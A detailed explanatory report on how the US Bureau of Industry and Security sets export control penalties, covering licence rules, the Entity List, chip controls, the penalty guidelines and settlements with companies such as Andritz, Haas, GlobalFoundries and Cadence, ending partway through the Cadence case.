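# Rising US Penalties for Export Control Violations under the Trump Administration

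## US export controls and who enforces them

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. The United States uses them to keep militarily useful technology from rivals, especially China and Russia, and punishes companies and people who break them. According to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, penalties for violations are rising, government-led training and outreach have slowed, and pending bills could raise fines further. CSIS concluded that a company's own compliance programme now matters more than ever.

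The slowdown in outreach matters more as penalties rise, because the rules are hard to follow without help. A company can break them by selling an ordinary product to the wrong customer, or by selling a foreign-made product in a foreign country. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a CSIS follow-up from November, again described a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry.

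### When an export needs a licence

The controls in this report cover dual-use items, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. These items range from commercial aircraft to semiconductors, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, by Gibson Dunn lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026). For example, an online shop and a weapons laboratory can use the same advanced AI chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its powers over dual-use items and sets the maximum penalties. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

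Most American exports need no licence. To find out whether a sale needs one, the exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any one of these can be enough to make a licence necessary.

Semiconductor controls show how much export rules can depend on the item being sold. On 7 October 2022, the United States imposed broad controls on advanced semiconductor technology. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, continued to sell Chinese customers slightly slower models, which BIS itself assessed as nearly as good for training AI. In October 2023, as CSIS (2025) recounted, the government extended the controls to a much larger set of chips and to more chipmaking equipment, so an exporter still relying on the 2022 rules could have broken the new ones. In 2025, BIS also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies had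 until then exported without a licence.

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will reach forbidden users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if certain reports accompany the sales.

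The same rule also controls chips according to how they are used. It now requires a licence for chips going to an overseas data centre that remotely supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or BIS's Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Because the requirement applies to chips that never enter China, sellers must find out whom a data centre serves, even if its owner has a clean record and is based in a friendly country. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use, because it judged that they pose no comparable threat.

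### The Entity List

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List, and BIS usually refuses it. In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and officials will review each application under a "presumption of denial", according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

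A listing is not legally a penalty. BIS listed the seven firms citing a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diversion, which was sufficient grounds. It did not find that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law seriously.

A listing on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist is less absolute than press accounts suggest, because officials can grant exceptions, and how freely they do so has varied a great deal. Revell (2026), for example, wrote in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the listing barred Megaspeed from American semiconductors. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the list, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 from the Bureau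 of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS granted 16 new ones from April to December 2025. BIS drew this comparison to flatter its present leaders, and it sets a full presidential term against nine months, but the annual rate still fell from over 500 to about 20.

A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury formally decides on listings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. Bessent said that Commerce "has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). This is one side's account of a dispute between cabinet members, but it suggests that Commerce can hold up a listing that the other departments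 favour.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to foreign affiliates in which listed parties own at least half, which brought in tens of thousands of companies. It suspended the rule weeks later, after trade talks between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. An exporter that signs a contract with one of these affiliates in December 2026 for delivery in the spring cannot be sure whether the sale will need a licence.

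### Why US rules reach foreign sales

US export control jurisdiction depends more on the goods than on who trades them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most items located in the United States, American items wherever they are, and some items made abroad with American inputs. Timura and Toussaint note that the controls can restrict a transaction entirely outside the United States between non-American parties.

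ECRA lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If a trader in Singapore sells American chips to a company in Shanghai, BIS can regulate the sale as a re-export, even though the chips do not cross an American border in that sale. Because ECRA also covers transfers within a country, the trader cannot avoid the rules by selling to another buyer in Singapore who is acting for someone else.

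BIS relies largely on its foreign direct product rules to control goods made abroad. Under these rules, an item made in a foreign factory with certain American technology or software counts as the "direct product" of that technology and can require an American licence. The legal column *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) points out that the rules can apply to a company with no American factory, staff or exports. Wilful violations are crimes. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million to settle allegations that it had improperly exported technology products to Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. A German company that wants to keep buying American technology has good reason to settle, even if it objects to answering to Washington for its sales to a Chinese customer.

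The direct product rules apply only to specified technologies, items and buyers, and other governments do not always impose matching controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that it is particularly concerned about the remaining differences between US and partner countries' controls on chipmaking equipment.

### From an order to a violation

Suppose a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List orders a machine from an American maker of chipmaking tools. The toolmaker's export staff classify the machine and check whether that class needs a licence for China. They also check the buyer's name, and the sale needs a licence because the buyer is listed. If the entry is like Megaspeed's, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including the machine, spare parts and software.

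The company can now apply for a licence. BIS and partner departments review the application with a presumption of refusal, and if BIS refuses, the company must give up the sale. BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 the year before. But Timura and Toussaint wrote in January 2026 that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. Both could be right, since the lawyers were especially concerned with commercially sensitive licences, and the average for all applications can stay about the same even when a few take much longer.

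A violation occurs when the seller ships the machine anyway. Sometimes the cause is carelessness, such as a clerk overlooking an alias. Sometimes the seller arranges for an affiliate in another country to forward the machine to the listed buyer, which breaks the rules just as shipping it directly would. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, for exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed party.

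AI chips are easier to hide than room-sized machines, and they tend to pass through more intermediaries. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to the indictment, the route ran through front companies in Southeast Asia. Each such sale can look like a lawful delivery to a customer in a permitted country, which helps explain why BIS now requires licences for exports to Malaysia and Singapore.

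To catch such diversion, BIS sends officers to check whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before shipment. The rest took place afterwards, when an inspector may discover that a rack of servers is missing but can do little to recover it. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. It completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters, more than eight for each action.

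### Who does what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export control rules, decides on licences and imposes civil fines and other administrative penalties, which do not require a criminal court. It had about 500 staff at the start of 2026 and has been adding enforcement personnel since. It also runs the national security investigations behind many of the Trump administration's tariffs. Other parts of the government sometimes draft its rules. The November 2026 chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters must still take questions about that rule to BIS.

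Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, has pledged a "dramatic increase" in enforcement, and BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025. But some former officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, as CBS News reported in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced on 3 December that Lutnick would testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Senators plan to ask how Nvidia's technology got to China despite the controls, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

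Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as Under Secretary for Industry and Security. He took office on 13 March 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*, and the bureau's *BIS leadership and offices* page still listed him at the top in May 2026. Under him, one side of the bureau handles rules and licences, and the other, Export Enforcement, investigates suspected violations. David Peters leads the investigators as Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *David Peters* page still gave him that title in August 2026. Peters told a House subcommittee that the risks to American technology had "never been higher" and that the administration was stepping up enforcement in all areas, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

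BIS can itself impose civil penalties for violations, even on a company that broke the rules by mistake. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, in which it must prove that the violation was wilful and can seek prison terms of up to 20 years. Its National Security Division handles these cases with local US attorneys' offices. Many cases involve both civil and criminal proceedings, with BIS agents gathering evidence that prosecutors then take to court.

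Two related sets of rules have their own penalties. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other defence articles under a separate law, the Arms Export Control Act. The Treasury administers economic sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular countries, companies and people, whatever the product. The maximum civil penalty for sanctions violations in 2025 was usually the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Sanctions and Export Enforcement Trends* (2025). The same sales can violate more than one set of rules. In October 2026 the American company Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 to resolve a criminal investigation into sales of networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer. The investigation covered both sanctions and export control violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ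 National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

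## How a penalty is set

When investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) find a possible violation, they can close the file, send a warning letter, start a civil case or refer the matter to the Justice Department. They follow the guidelines in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS accepts there that many violations are isolated mistakes caused by carelessness or an honest misreading of the rules. It often responds to these with a warning letter or no action, which helps explain why it issues so many more warning letters than fines.

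If BIS decides to fine a company, it starts from a base penalty that depends on the value of the goods, how serious the conduct was and whether the company reported itself. BIS then adjusts that figure up or down, within a maximum that Congress has set.

### Mistakes, knowledge and crime

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company for an honest mistake, so it can bring civil cases in far more situations than prosecutors can bring criminal ones, as it pointed out when it revised its guidelines in 2016. For example, it fined Integra Technologies $3.3 million for selling transistors and related products through distributors to eight customers in Russia. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Exports to Russia Hit with $3.3 Million Penalty* (2026), Integra knew where its goods were going but not that they needed a licence, because it had no procedure for regularly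 checking changes to the rules.

Some charges require knowledge, such as going ahead with a sale while knowing that it breaks the rules. But the EAR definition of knowledge is broad. It covers certainty, near certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a seller that suspects a customer is a front for a forbidden buyer cannot protect itself by not asking.

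The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026) concerns an Ohio company that supplies equipment for making the tops of drinks cans and had nine employees in 2025. Between March 2023 and March 2025, the company sent ten shipments of spare parts, worth a total of $264,721, to a can maker in Russia. It had searched the government's list of prohibited parties for the customer and found nothing, but the parts needed a licence for Russia regardless of the buyer.

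For the first eight shipments, BIS charged only the basic violation, which requires no knowledge. In December 2024, the company's bank refused to process two payments because of the embargo on Russia. The company asked the bank and its lawyers questions, but it also asked the customer whether it would reissue the orders in a partner's name. Two more shipments left in March 2025, with paperwork that named a Turkish construction company as the final recipient. BIS charged these two as knowing violations. The difference was that the company now had a warning that the sales might be illegal, since it had known all along that its parts were going to Russia.

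For a criminal conviction under ECRA, prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful and did it anyway. A conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

### The legal maximum

Congress set the civil maximum in ECRA as the greater of two amounts. If V is the transaction value, then:

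Maximum fine for one violation = the greater of $374,474 and 2 × V

The 2018 act set the fixed sum at $300,000, and the government adjusts it for inflation. It was $364,992 in 2024 and rose to $374,474 on 15 January 2025. BIS still used that figure in its charging letter to Container Manufacturing on 18 August 2026, so no increase for 2026 had taken effect by then.

The maximum penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the goods, whichever is greater. The fixed sum applies to goods worth less than $187,237, so a company could legally owe $374,474 for shipping a $50 gearbox. For goods worth more than that threshold, the maximum is twice their value. The Bureau of Industry and Security fined Applied Materials $252 million, which it described as the most the law allowed on about $126 million of goods.

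Because the maximum applies to each violation, the total a company can be fined also depends on how it splits up its sales. One unlawful shipment worth $100,000 carries a maximum of $374,474. Sending the same goods in 100 shipments of $1,000 each raises the maximum to about $37.4 million. A maker of cheap spare parts can therefore face a larger maximum than a company that sells one expensive machine.

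A single shipment can also produce several violations. BIS gives the example of an exporter who innocently misclassifies an item, then ships it without the required licence, states the wrong category in the export filing and wrongly states that no licence was necessary. This one error leads to three violations, with a combined maximum penalty of at least $1,123,422. In a settlement, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction, but it reserves the right to charge all of them if the company refuses to settle.

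### The four base penalties

Few companies contest their cases, so the settlement guidelines matter more in practice than the legal maximum. BIS determines the base penalty by asking whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily.

| | The company disclosed it | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious case | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
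| Egregious case | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

An egregious case is a particularly serious one that calls for a strong response. The director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement decides which cases qualify, based mainly on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much harm the export did or could have done to national security or foreign policy.

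Whether a case is found egregious matters much more for cheap goods than for expensive ones. If a company makes one unlawful sale of $1 million and does not report it, its base penalty can reach $1 million in a non-egregious case and $2 million in an egregious one. For a $1,000 part, the maximum rises from $1,000 to $374,474. A large exporter of costly machines can therefore estimate its worst case from its invoices, while a small seller of parts depends almost entirely on how one official judges its conduct.

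BIS then adjusts the base penalty for the circumstances of the case. Wilfulness, concealment, the involvement of senior managers and harm to national security raise the fine. Cooperation, prompt corrective action and evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence if the company had applied reduce it. The licence argument is of little use to a company that sold to a buyer on the Entity List, since BIS usually refuses those licences. The company's compliance programme, size and record of earlier violations can raise or lower the fine.

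### What changed in September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last revised its penalty guidelines on 16 September 2024, four months before President Trump returned to office. An online copy from late August 2026 has the same text, so the Trump administration has been setting its fines under guidelines it inherited.

The most important change concerned large sales. Under the old guidelines, the base penalty in a non-egregious case could not exceed $125,000 per violation if the company disclosed it, or $250,000 if it did not. In *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a $100 million sale that a company disclosed itself. BIS considered the old $125,000 limit for such a sale too low to deter anyone or to make companies invest in compliance. The limit for the same sale is now $50 million.

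The revised BIS guidelines raised the possible fines for very large transactions but lowered the starting point for some small ones. The old guidelines sorted undisclosed violations into value brackets and rounded up, so a $100,000 sale had a scheduled amount of $170,000. BIS now starts from no more than the $100,000 value of the sale.

BIS also removed the fixed percentages that it had attached to some mitigating factors. A first offence used to bring a reduction of up to 25 percent. BIS argued that companies had come to feel entitled to these reductions, even when aggravating factors cancelled them out. It dropped a limit that had kept it from considering violations more than five years old. It also stopped letting companies spend part of a suspended fine on improving their compliance programmes, arguing that they should be paying for those anyway.

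### Reporting a violation

Voluntary self-disclosure halves the maximum base penalty. BIS also treats it as an aggravating factor if a company discovers a significant violation and deliberately does not report it. BIS announced this policy in April 2023 and added it to the regulations in September 2024. Under the earlier guidelines, a company that did not report a violation lost only the reduction it would have received for disclosing.

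A company that has committed one non-egregious violation, a $1 million sale, risks a base penalty of up to $500,000 if it reports the sale and up to $1 million if it stays silent and BIS finds out. Judging by these ceilings alone, silence is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below one half. The true threshold is lower, because BIS closes many disclosures without a fine and can increase the penalty if a company chose not to report. But the discount for reporting may still be too small to persuade companies that believe BIS rarely finds violations on its own.

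The rule on nondisclosure applies only to violations a company has discovered. A company that never checks its old sales cannot deliberately hide violations in them. BIS can still count a weak compliance programme against the company, or argue that its managers should have known about them.

The procedure for disclosing a violation depends on how serious it is. For minor or technical errors, such as an immaterial mistake in an export filing, a company can send a short account and combine a quarter's worth of errors in one report. BIS generally resolves these reports within 60 days, either by issuing a warning letter or by taking no action. For a significant violation, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible and then has 180 days to submit a full account, unless BIS grants an extension. Missing the deadline can reduce or eliminate the credit for disclosing, though it is not a further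 violation.

### Andritz: half the value of the goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not usually name the base penalty in its settlement orders, so outsiders have to infer it from the numbers. This is easiest for Andritz Inc., a Pennsylvania subsidiary of an Austrian company. Andritz makes refiner plates, which are parts for machines that process paper pulp. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Andritz, Inc*, it sent 36 shipments of plates worth $3,154,794.36 to a sister company in Germany, which forwarded them to Russia without a licence.

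BIS announced the licence requirement for these plates on 23 May 2023. The first five shipments went out two days later. BIS found no evidence that anyone had used the plates for military purposes or could, although it noted that wood and flax pulp could have military applications. Andritz investigated at once and disclosed the sales.

Andritz's fine was $1,577,397.18, exactly half the value of the goods. That is the highest base penalty allowed in a non-egregious case that the company has disclosed, and because the amounts match to the cent, BIS almost certainly used it. The fine was around 11 percent of the legal maximum for the 36 shipments, which was about $13.9 million. If BIS had called the case egregious, the base penalty could have reached about $6.9 million even with the disclosure.

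Andritz disclosed its violations in good time, took immediate steps and cooperated, but it still paid the full 50 percent of the value of its goods. Integra, which also disclosed its violations, was fined just over 49 percent. In these two cases, the other mitigating factors led to little or no visible reduction beyond the expected discount for disclosure.

The 2024 revision's removal of the $125,000 cap hardly affected the Andritz calculation. The cap would have applied to only one of the 36 shipments and lowered the total by about $27,000. Andritz might have paid considerably less under the old percentage reductions, but the order doesn't include enough information to calculate how much.

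### Haas: 51 times the value of the goods

Haas Automation, a Californian maker of machine tools, agreed to pay $1.5 million over parts worth about $29,254. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Haas Automation, Inc* covers 41 sales of parts such as gearboxes and battery kits. The parts went through distributors to six Chinese and two Russian organisations on the Entity List, including institutes that work on space and naval electronics. Haas was also charged with making inaccurate export filings for shipments to Russia.

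Haas had checked customers against the list when it first sold them a machine, but it did not always check again when they ordered parts. Most of these customers were added to the list after they bought their machines. Some of the later sales are harder to excuse. In several cases the customer's name matched an entry on the list exactly or almost exactly, and Haas did not look into it. Three of the sales took place after Haas knew BIS was examining its export procedures.

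Twice the value of the parts is only about $58,500, so for the 41 sales BIS could approach $1.5 million only by using the fixed sum per violation. The legal maximum for all 42 violations was at least $15.7 million, and Haas paid less than a tenth of that.

BIS does not mention a self-disclosure or name the base penalty. It most likely treated the case as egregious and undisclosed, because a non-egregious base for the 41 sales could not have exceeded $29,254. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, settled with Haas at the same time over an overlapping set of Russian sales. OFAC determined that Haas had not voluntarily disclosed its 21 apparent violations and that eight of them were egregious. OFAC's findings support the inference about BIS but do not prove it. BIS might instead have started from a lower base and raised it for aggravating factors,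 or assigned a high, unpublished value to the shipments behind the inaccurate filings.

The parts were worth little by themselves, but they kept much more expensive machines running for military-linked customers. A fine based on their price would have been too small to matter to Haas. BIS signed the order on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, so heavy fines on cheap goods are not new.

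### Hallewell: one flight to Moscow

The order against Hallewell Ventures is the hardest to interpret. Hallewell is a British Virgin Islands company that owned a Bombardier business jet with American engines. It finished paying $73 million for the jet in February 2022. On 12 March, soon after the United States began requiring a licence for such flights, the jet flew from the Maldives to Moscow and stayed for 25 days. An exception for short visits allows at most 14 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security charged Hallewell and its owner, Albert Avdolyan, with one violation and fined them $374,474, exactly the fixed sum.

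Whether Hallewell's fine was severe depends on how BIS valued the flight. If the transaction value was the price of the jet, the maximum was about $146 million and the fine was less than 0.3 percent of it. But the flight to Moscow involved no sale. When invoices and similar documents do not show a value, BIS may consider the item's market value or the violator's gain. For a leased item, it generally uses the value of the lease. If BIS used what a charter would have cost, the legal maximum was probably the fixed sum, which Hallewell paid in full.

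The exact match suggests that BIS treated $374,474 as the maximum, which would fit an egregious, undisclosed case, but the two sides may simply have agreed on a convenient number. BIS does not explain its reasoning, and the fine is consistent with more than one base penalty because each is an amount "up to" a ceiling.

The choice of charges probably mattered more than the choice of base. BIS recorded over 70 further flights and maintenance events but charged none of them, although it noted that any flight after an unlicensed re-export is another violation. Charging 70 more violations at the fixed sum would have raised the maximum penalty by $26 million.

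### Suspended fines, credits and audits

A company may pay less than the announced fine because BIS can suspend part of it for a probation period and collect that part only if the company breaks the terms. BIS suspended $1.5 million of Integra's $3.3 million fine because the company had limited means.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also give credit for money that a company pays to another agency. Unicat Catalyst Technologies sold $391,183 of catalysts that it knew were going to Iran, and BIS fined it the same amount. Under the settlement, whatever Unicat pays OFAC counts towards that fine. Haas also received a token credit of $9,000, and BIS suspended half of Cadence Design Systems' $95 million fine until the company paid a criminal penalty. Adding up the penalties that different agencies announce can therefore count some money twice.

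Many settlements also impose compliance duties that take money and attention. Haas must hire outside experts for two annual audits of its export compliance and give BIS the results. Luminultra Technologies, which sold testing equipment to Iran, must complete annual audits for three years and train its staff.

### Denial orders

For a company that depends on foreign trade, losing the right to export can be worse than a fine. A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. The order also makes it unlawful for others, including suppliers and freight companies, to take part in such exports with them.

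BIS often suspends a denial order instead of enforcing it immediately. The suspension can last several years, and BIS can activate the order if the company breaks the settlement. In November 2024, M&M Wireless and three individuals settled 94 charges of false statements and poor record-keeping. They paid no fine but accepted a suspended three-year denial order and had to complete compliance training. BIS has formally listed settlements without a fine among its options since 2024. It intends them for cases too serious for a warning letter that are not egregious and have done no serious harm to national security.

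Even when BIS imposes only a fine, it can issue a denial order if the company doesn't pay on time. BIS could have barred Andritz, Hallewell or Container Manufacturing from exporting for a year if they had paid late.

Before it has finished a case, BIS can also issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen. It can do this without first hearing the other side. It can renew the order, for up to a year at a time if the violations form a continuing pattern, as it has done with several Russian airlines. After a criminal conviction for certain offences, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years. It issued 29 of these post-conviction orders in fiscal year 2025, many of them against people who had smuggled guns or ammunition to Mexico.

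### How much BIS can still decide

The formulas set maximum penalties, and BIS has wide discretion to impose smaller ones. The table compares five settlements. The legal maximums are calculated from the charges and values that BIS published.

| Company | Value of goods | Violations | Fine | Fine divided by value | Share of legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andritz | $3,154,794 | 36 | $1,577,397 | 0.5 | About 11% |
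| Haas | $29,254 | 42 | $1,500,000 | 51 | Under 10% |
| Container Manufacturing | $264,721 | 10 | $1,000,000 | 3.8 | 27% |
| Luminultra | $33,661 | 2 | $685,051 | 20 | 91% |
| Hallewell | $73 million (the jet) | 1 | $374,474 | 0.005 | 100%, or under 0.3% |

Some of these differences make sense. Andritz disclosed its violations, while Container Manufacturing did not, according to Export Law Blog's *Ohio Company Settles Charges for Exports of Can-Making Equipment to Russia*. Luminultra knowingly sold to Iran and gave false information in an export filing. But nobody could have used the guidelines to predict that Luminultra would pay 91 percent of its maximum and Haas less than 10 percent, even though Haas had kept selling to listed buyers during an inquiry. BIS may be aiming for a total that seems proportionate to the whole case. If so, a company can predict little about its penalty from the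 number of charges.

The size of a reduction is just as hard to trace. Indium Corporation shipped about $96,506 of solder materials to Russia and paid a $180,000 penalty, nearly twice the value of the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the company had earned a significant reduction by cooperating and taking corrective steps. BIS did not publish the starting figure, so other companies cannot tell how much the cooperation lowered the penalty.

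The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given itself discretion in setting penalties. It attaches no numerical weight to any factor, may consider other factors it thinks relevant, and does not treat its earlier settlements as binding. Companies have no right to a settlement offer. The 2024 guidelines set ceilings that are easier to calculate than the old brackets, but removing the percentages made the final figure harder to predict. BIS's penalties page nevertheless describes the guidelines as a step towards "greater transparency and predictability". The law firm blog CM Trade Law listed increased discretion for BIS among the main effects of the revision.

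There are some checks on that discretion. An internal review board advises the Assistant Secretary on whether cases are consistent and fair, and the Assistant Secretary signs the final orders. A company can also reject a settlement and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. This is risky because BIS can then add charges, and it warns that penalties will usually be higher than under the guidelines. In one contested case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) upheld a fine of $31,425,760 against a company called Nordic and refused to suspend any of it. Nordic had also made false statements to investigators. Most companies in Nordic's position would rather negotiate, so there are few rulings on the limits of BIS's discretion.

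### Reporting to the Justice Department

A company that suspects its staff broke the rules wilfully has to think about prosecutors as well as BIS. The Justice Department's new policy rewards companies that report themselves, cooperate and correct the problem. The best result is a declination, in which prosecutors decide not to bring charges. Bosch received the first declination under the policy but still had to pay $36 million.

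A company that comes close to qualifying can receive a "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps to the terms. Extreme Networks obtained the first of these from the Justice Department's National Security Division in October 2026. Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ “near-miss” non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, put the combined penalties from the department and OFAC at more than $2.5 million.

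BIS can refer a violation to the Justice Department even if the company reported it, so a report that halves a civil fine can also start a criminal investigation. The risk is small for a careless mistake. If emails show that managers knew a sale was illegal, the company has good reason to report the sale to both agencies at the same time.

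## The main cases of 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries about 3 percent of the value of the goods it had shipped without a licence. In February 2026, it fined Applied Materials 200 percent of the value of its unlicensed shipments. Both companies had supplied SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, or a firm affiliated with it, and BIS accepted that both had made a mistake.

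The table covers six settlements, with percentages calculated from the values and fines that BIS published.

| Company | Settled | Value of goods | Fine | Fine as share of value | Did it report itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | November 2024 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% | Yes |
| Cadence | July 2025 | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% | No sign of it |
| Exyte | December 2025 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | Yes |
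| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% | No sign of it |
| Coastal PVA | April 2026 | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 425% | No, BIS asked first |
| Bosch | June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | Yes |

Four of the six companies supplied SMIC or its affiliates, which the US government added to the Entity List in December 2020. Most of the exports in Cadence's case went to a Chinese military university, and Bosch sold to Huawei.

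### GlobalFoundries: an error in one data field

GlobalFoundries, based in New York State, makes chips to other companies' designs. It produces them on thin silicon discs called wafers, then sends these to a packaging firm of the customer's choice, which tests the chips and assembles them into finished parts. In February 2020 a Chinese customer asked GlobalFoundries to use SJ Semiconductor, a packaging firm in China. Sending wafers there was legal until December, when the US government added SJ Semiconductor to the Entity List because of its ties to SMIC.

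GlobalFoundries knew that SJ Semiconductor was listed and had software to block shipments to listed companies. But according to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), staff had entered the customer, not SJ Semiconductor, as the recipient of the goods. The software checked only the buyer and the recipient, so it missed SJ Semiconductor's name, which was in the address field for every shipment. Between February 2021 and October 2022, GlobalFoundries sent SJ Semiconductor 74 shipments worth $17,101,679.

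A second GlobalFoundries customer also used SJ Semiconductor for packaging. Staff had filled in the form correctly for that customer, so the software blocked the shipments. GlobalFoundries applied for a licence, which BIS approved from 30 August 2021. For more than a year, the company supplied SJ Semiconductor legally for this customer while its illegal shipments for the first customer continued.

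GlobalFoundries reported the violations in April and November 2023, and BIS fined it $500,000. The legal maximum, based on the value of each shipment, was about $48.5 million, so the company paid roughly 1 percent of it. The base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case could have reached half the value of the goods, or $8.6 million. Even under the old cap of $125,000 per violation, which BIS had abolished six weeks before the fine, the base penalty could have been about $3.8 million.

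BIS (2024) attributed the "significant reduction" to the company's disclosure, cooperation and corrective steps. John Sonderman, then director of the Office of Export Enforcement, called such reductions the main incentive of the disclosure policy. BIS may also have lowered the fine because it would probably have granted a licence, though it did not give this reason. Its guidelines allow a reduction on that ground, and it had already licensed shipments to the same recipient.

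### Cadence: reason to know

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. From 2015 to 2020, its Chinese subsidiary sold or lent about $45.3 million worth of tools and chip designs to a customer it called Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, this name was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. The university had been on the Entity List since February 2015 for using American processors in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials linked to work on nuclear explosives.

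BIS charged Cadence with having "reason to know" who its customer was, and found evidence in several departments. The customer's address in Cadence's database, 54 Beiya Road, does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. A few months after the listing, an employee emailed colleagues about what to call the customer and described the subject as "too sensitive". Sales staff prepared training invitations that named the university, and engineers supervised an installation on its campus. A technician called one site a "military based campus".

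Senior managers had clues as well. In 2016 the vice president for Asia Pacific told a colleague that the customer designed chips for TianHe, and Cadence then sold the customer more than $43 million of goods. In January 2019 Cadence asked the customer for a written assurance that no forbidden user was involved, but such an assurance meant little because Cadence's own engineers visited the forbidden user's campus. In April 2020 a credit manager remarked that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

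Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020 and stopped the sales. But the company then transferred the customer's software and designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with the customer and that one Cadence employee called "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer separately, because passing on goods with reason to know that they were exported illegally is also a violation. It brought three more charges because Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron could still download software after Cadence cut them off, though most of those downloads were unusable without a key.

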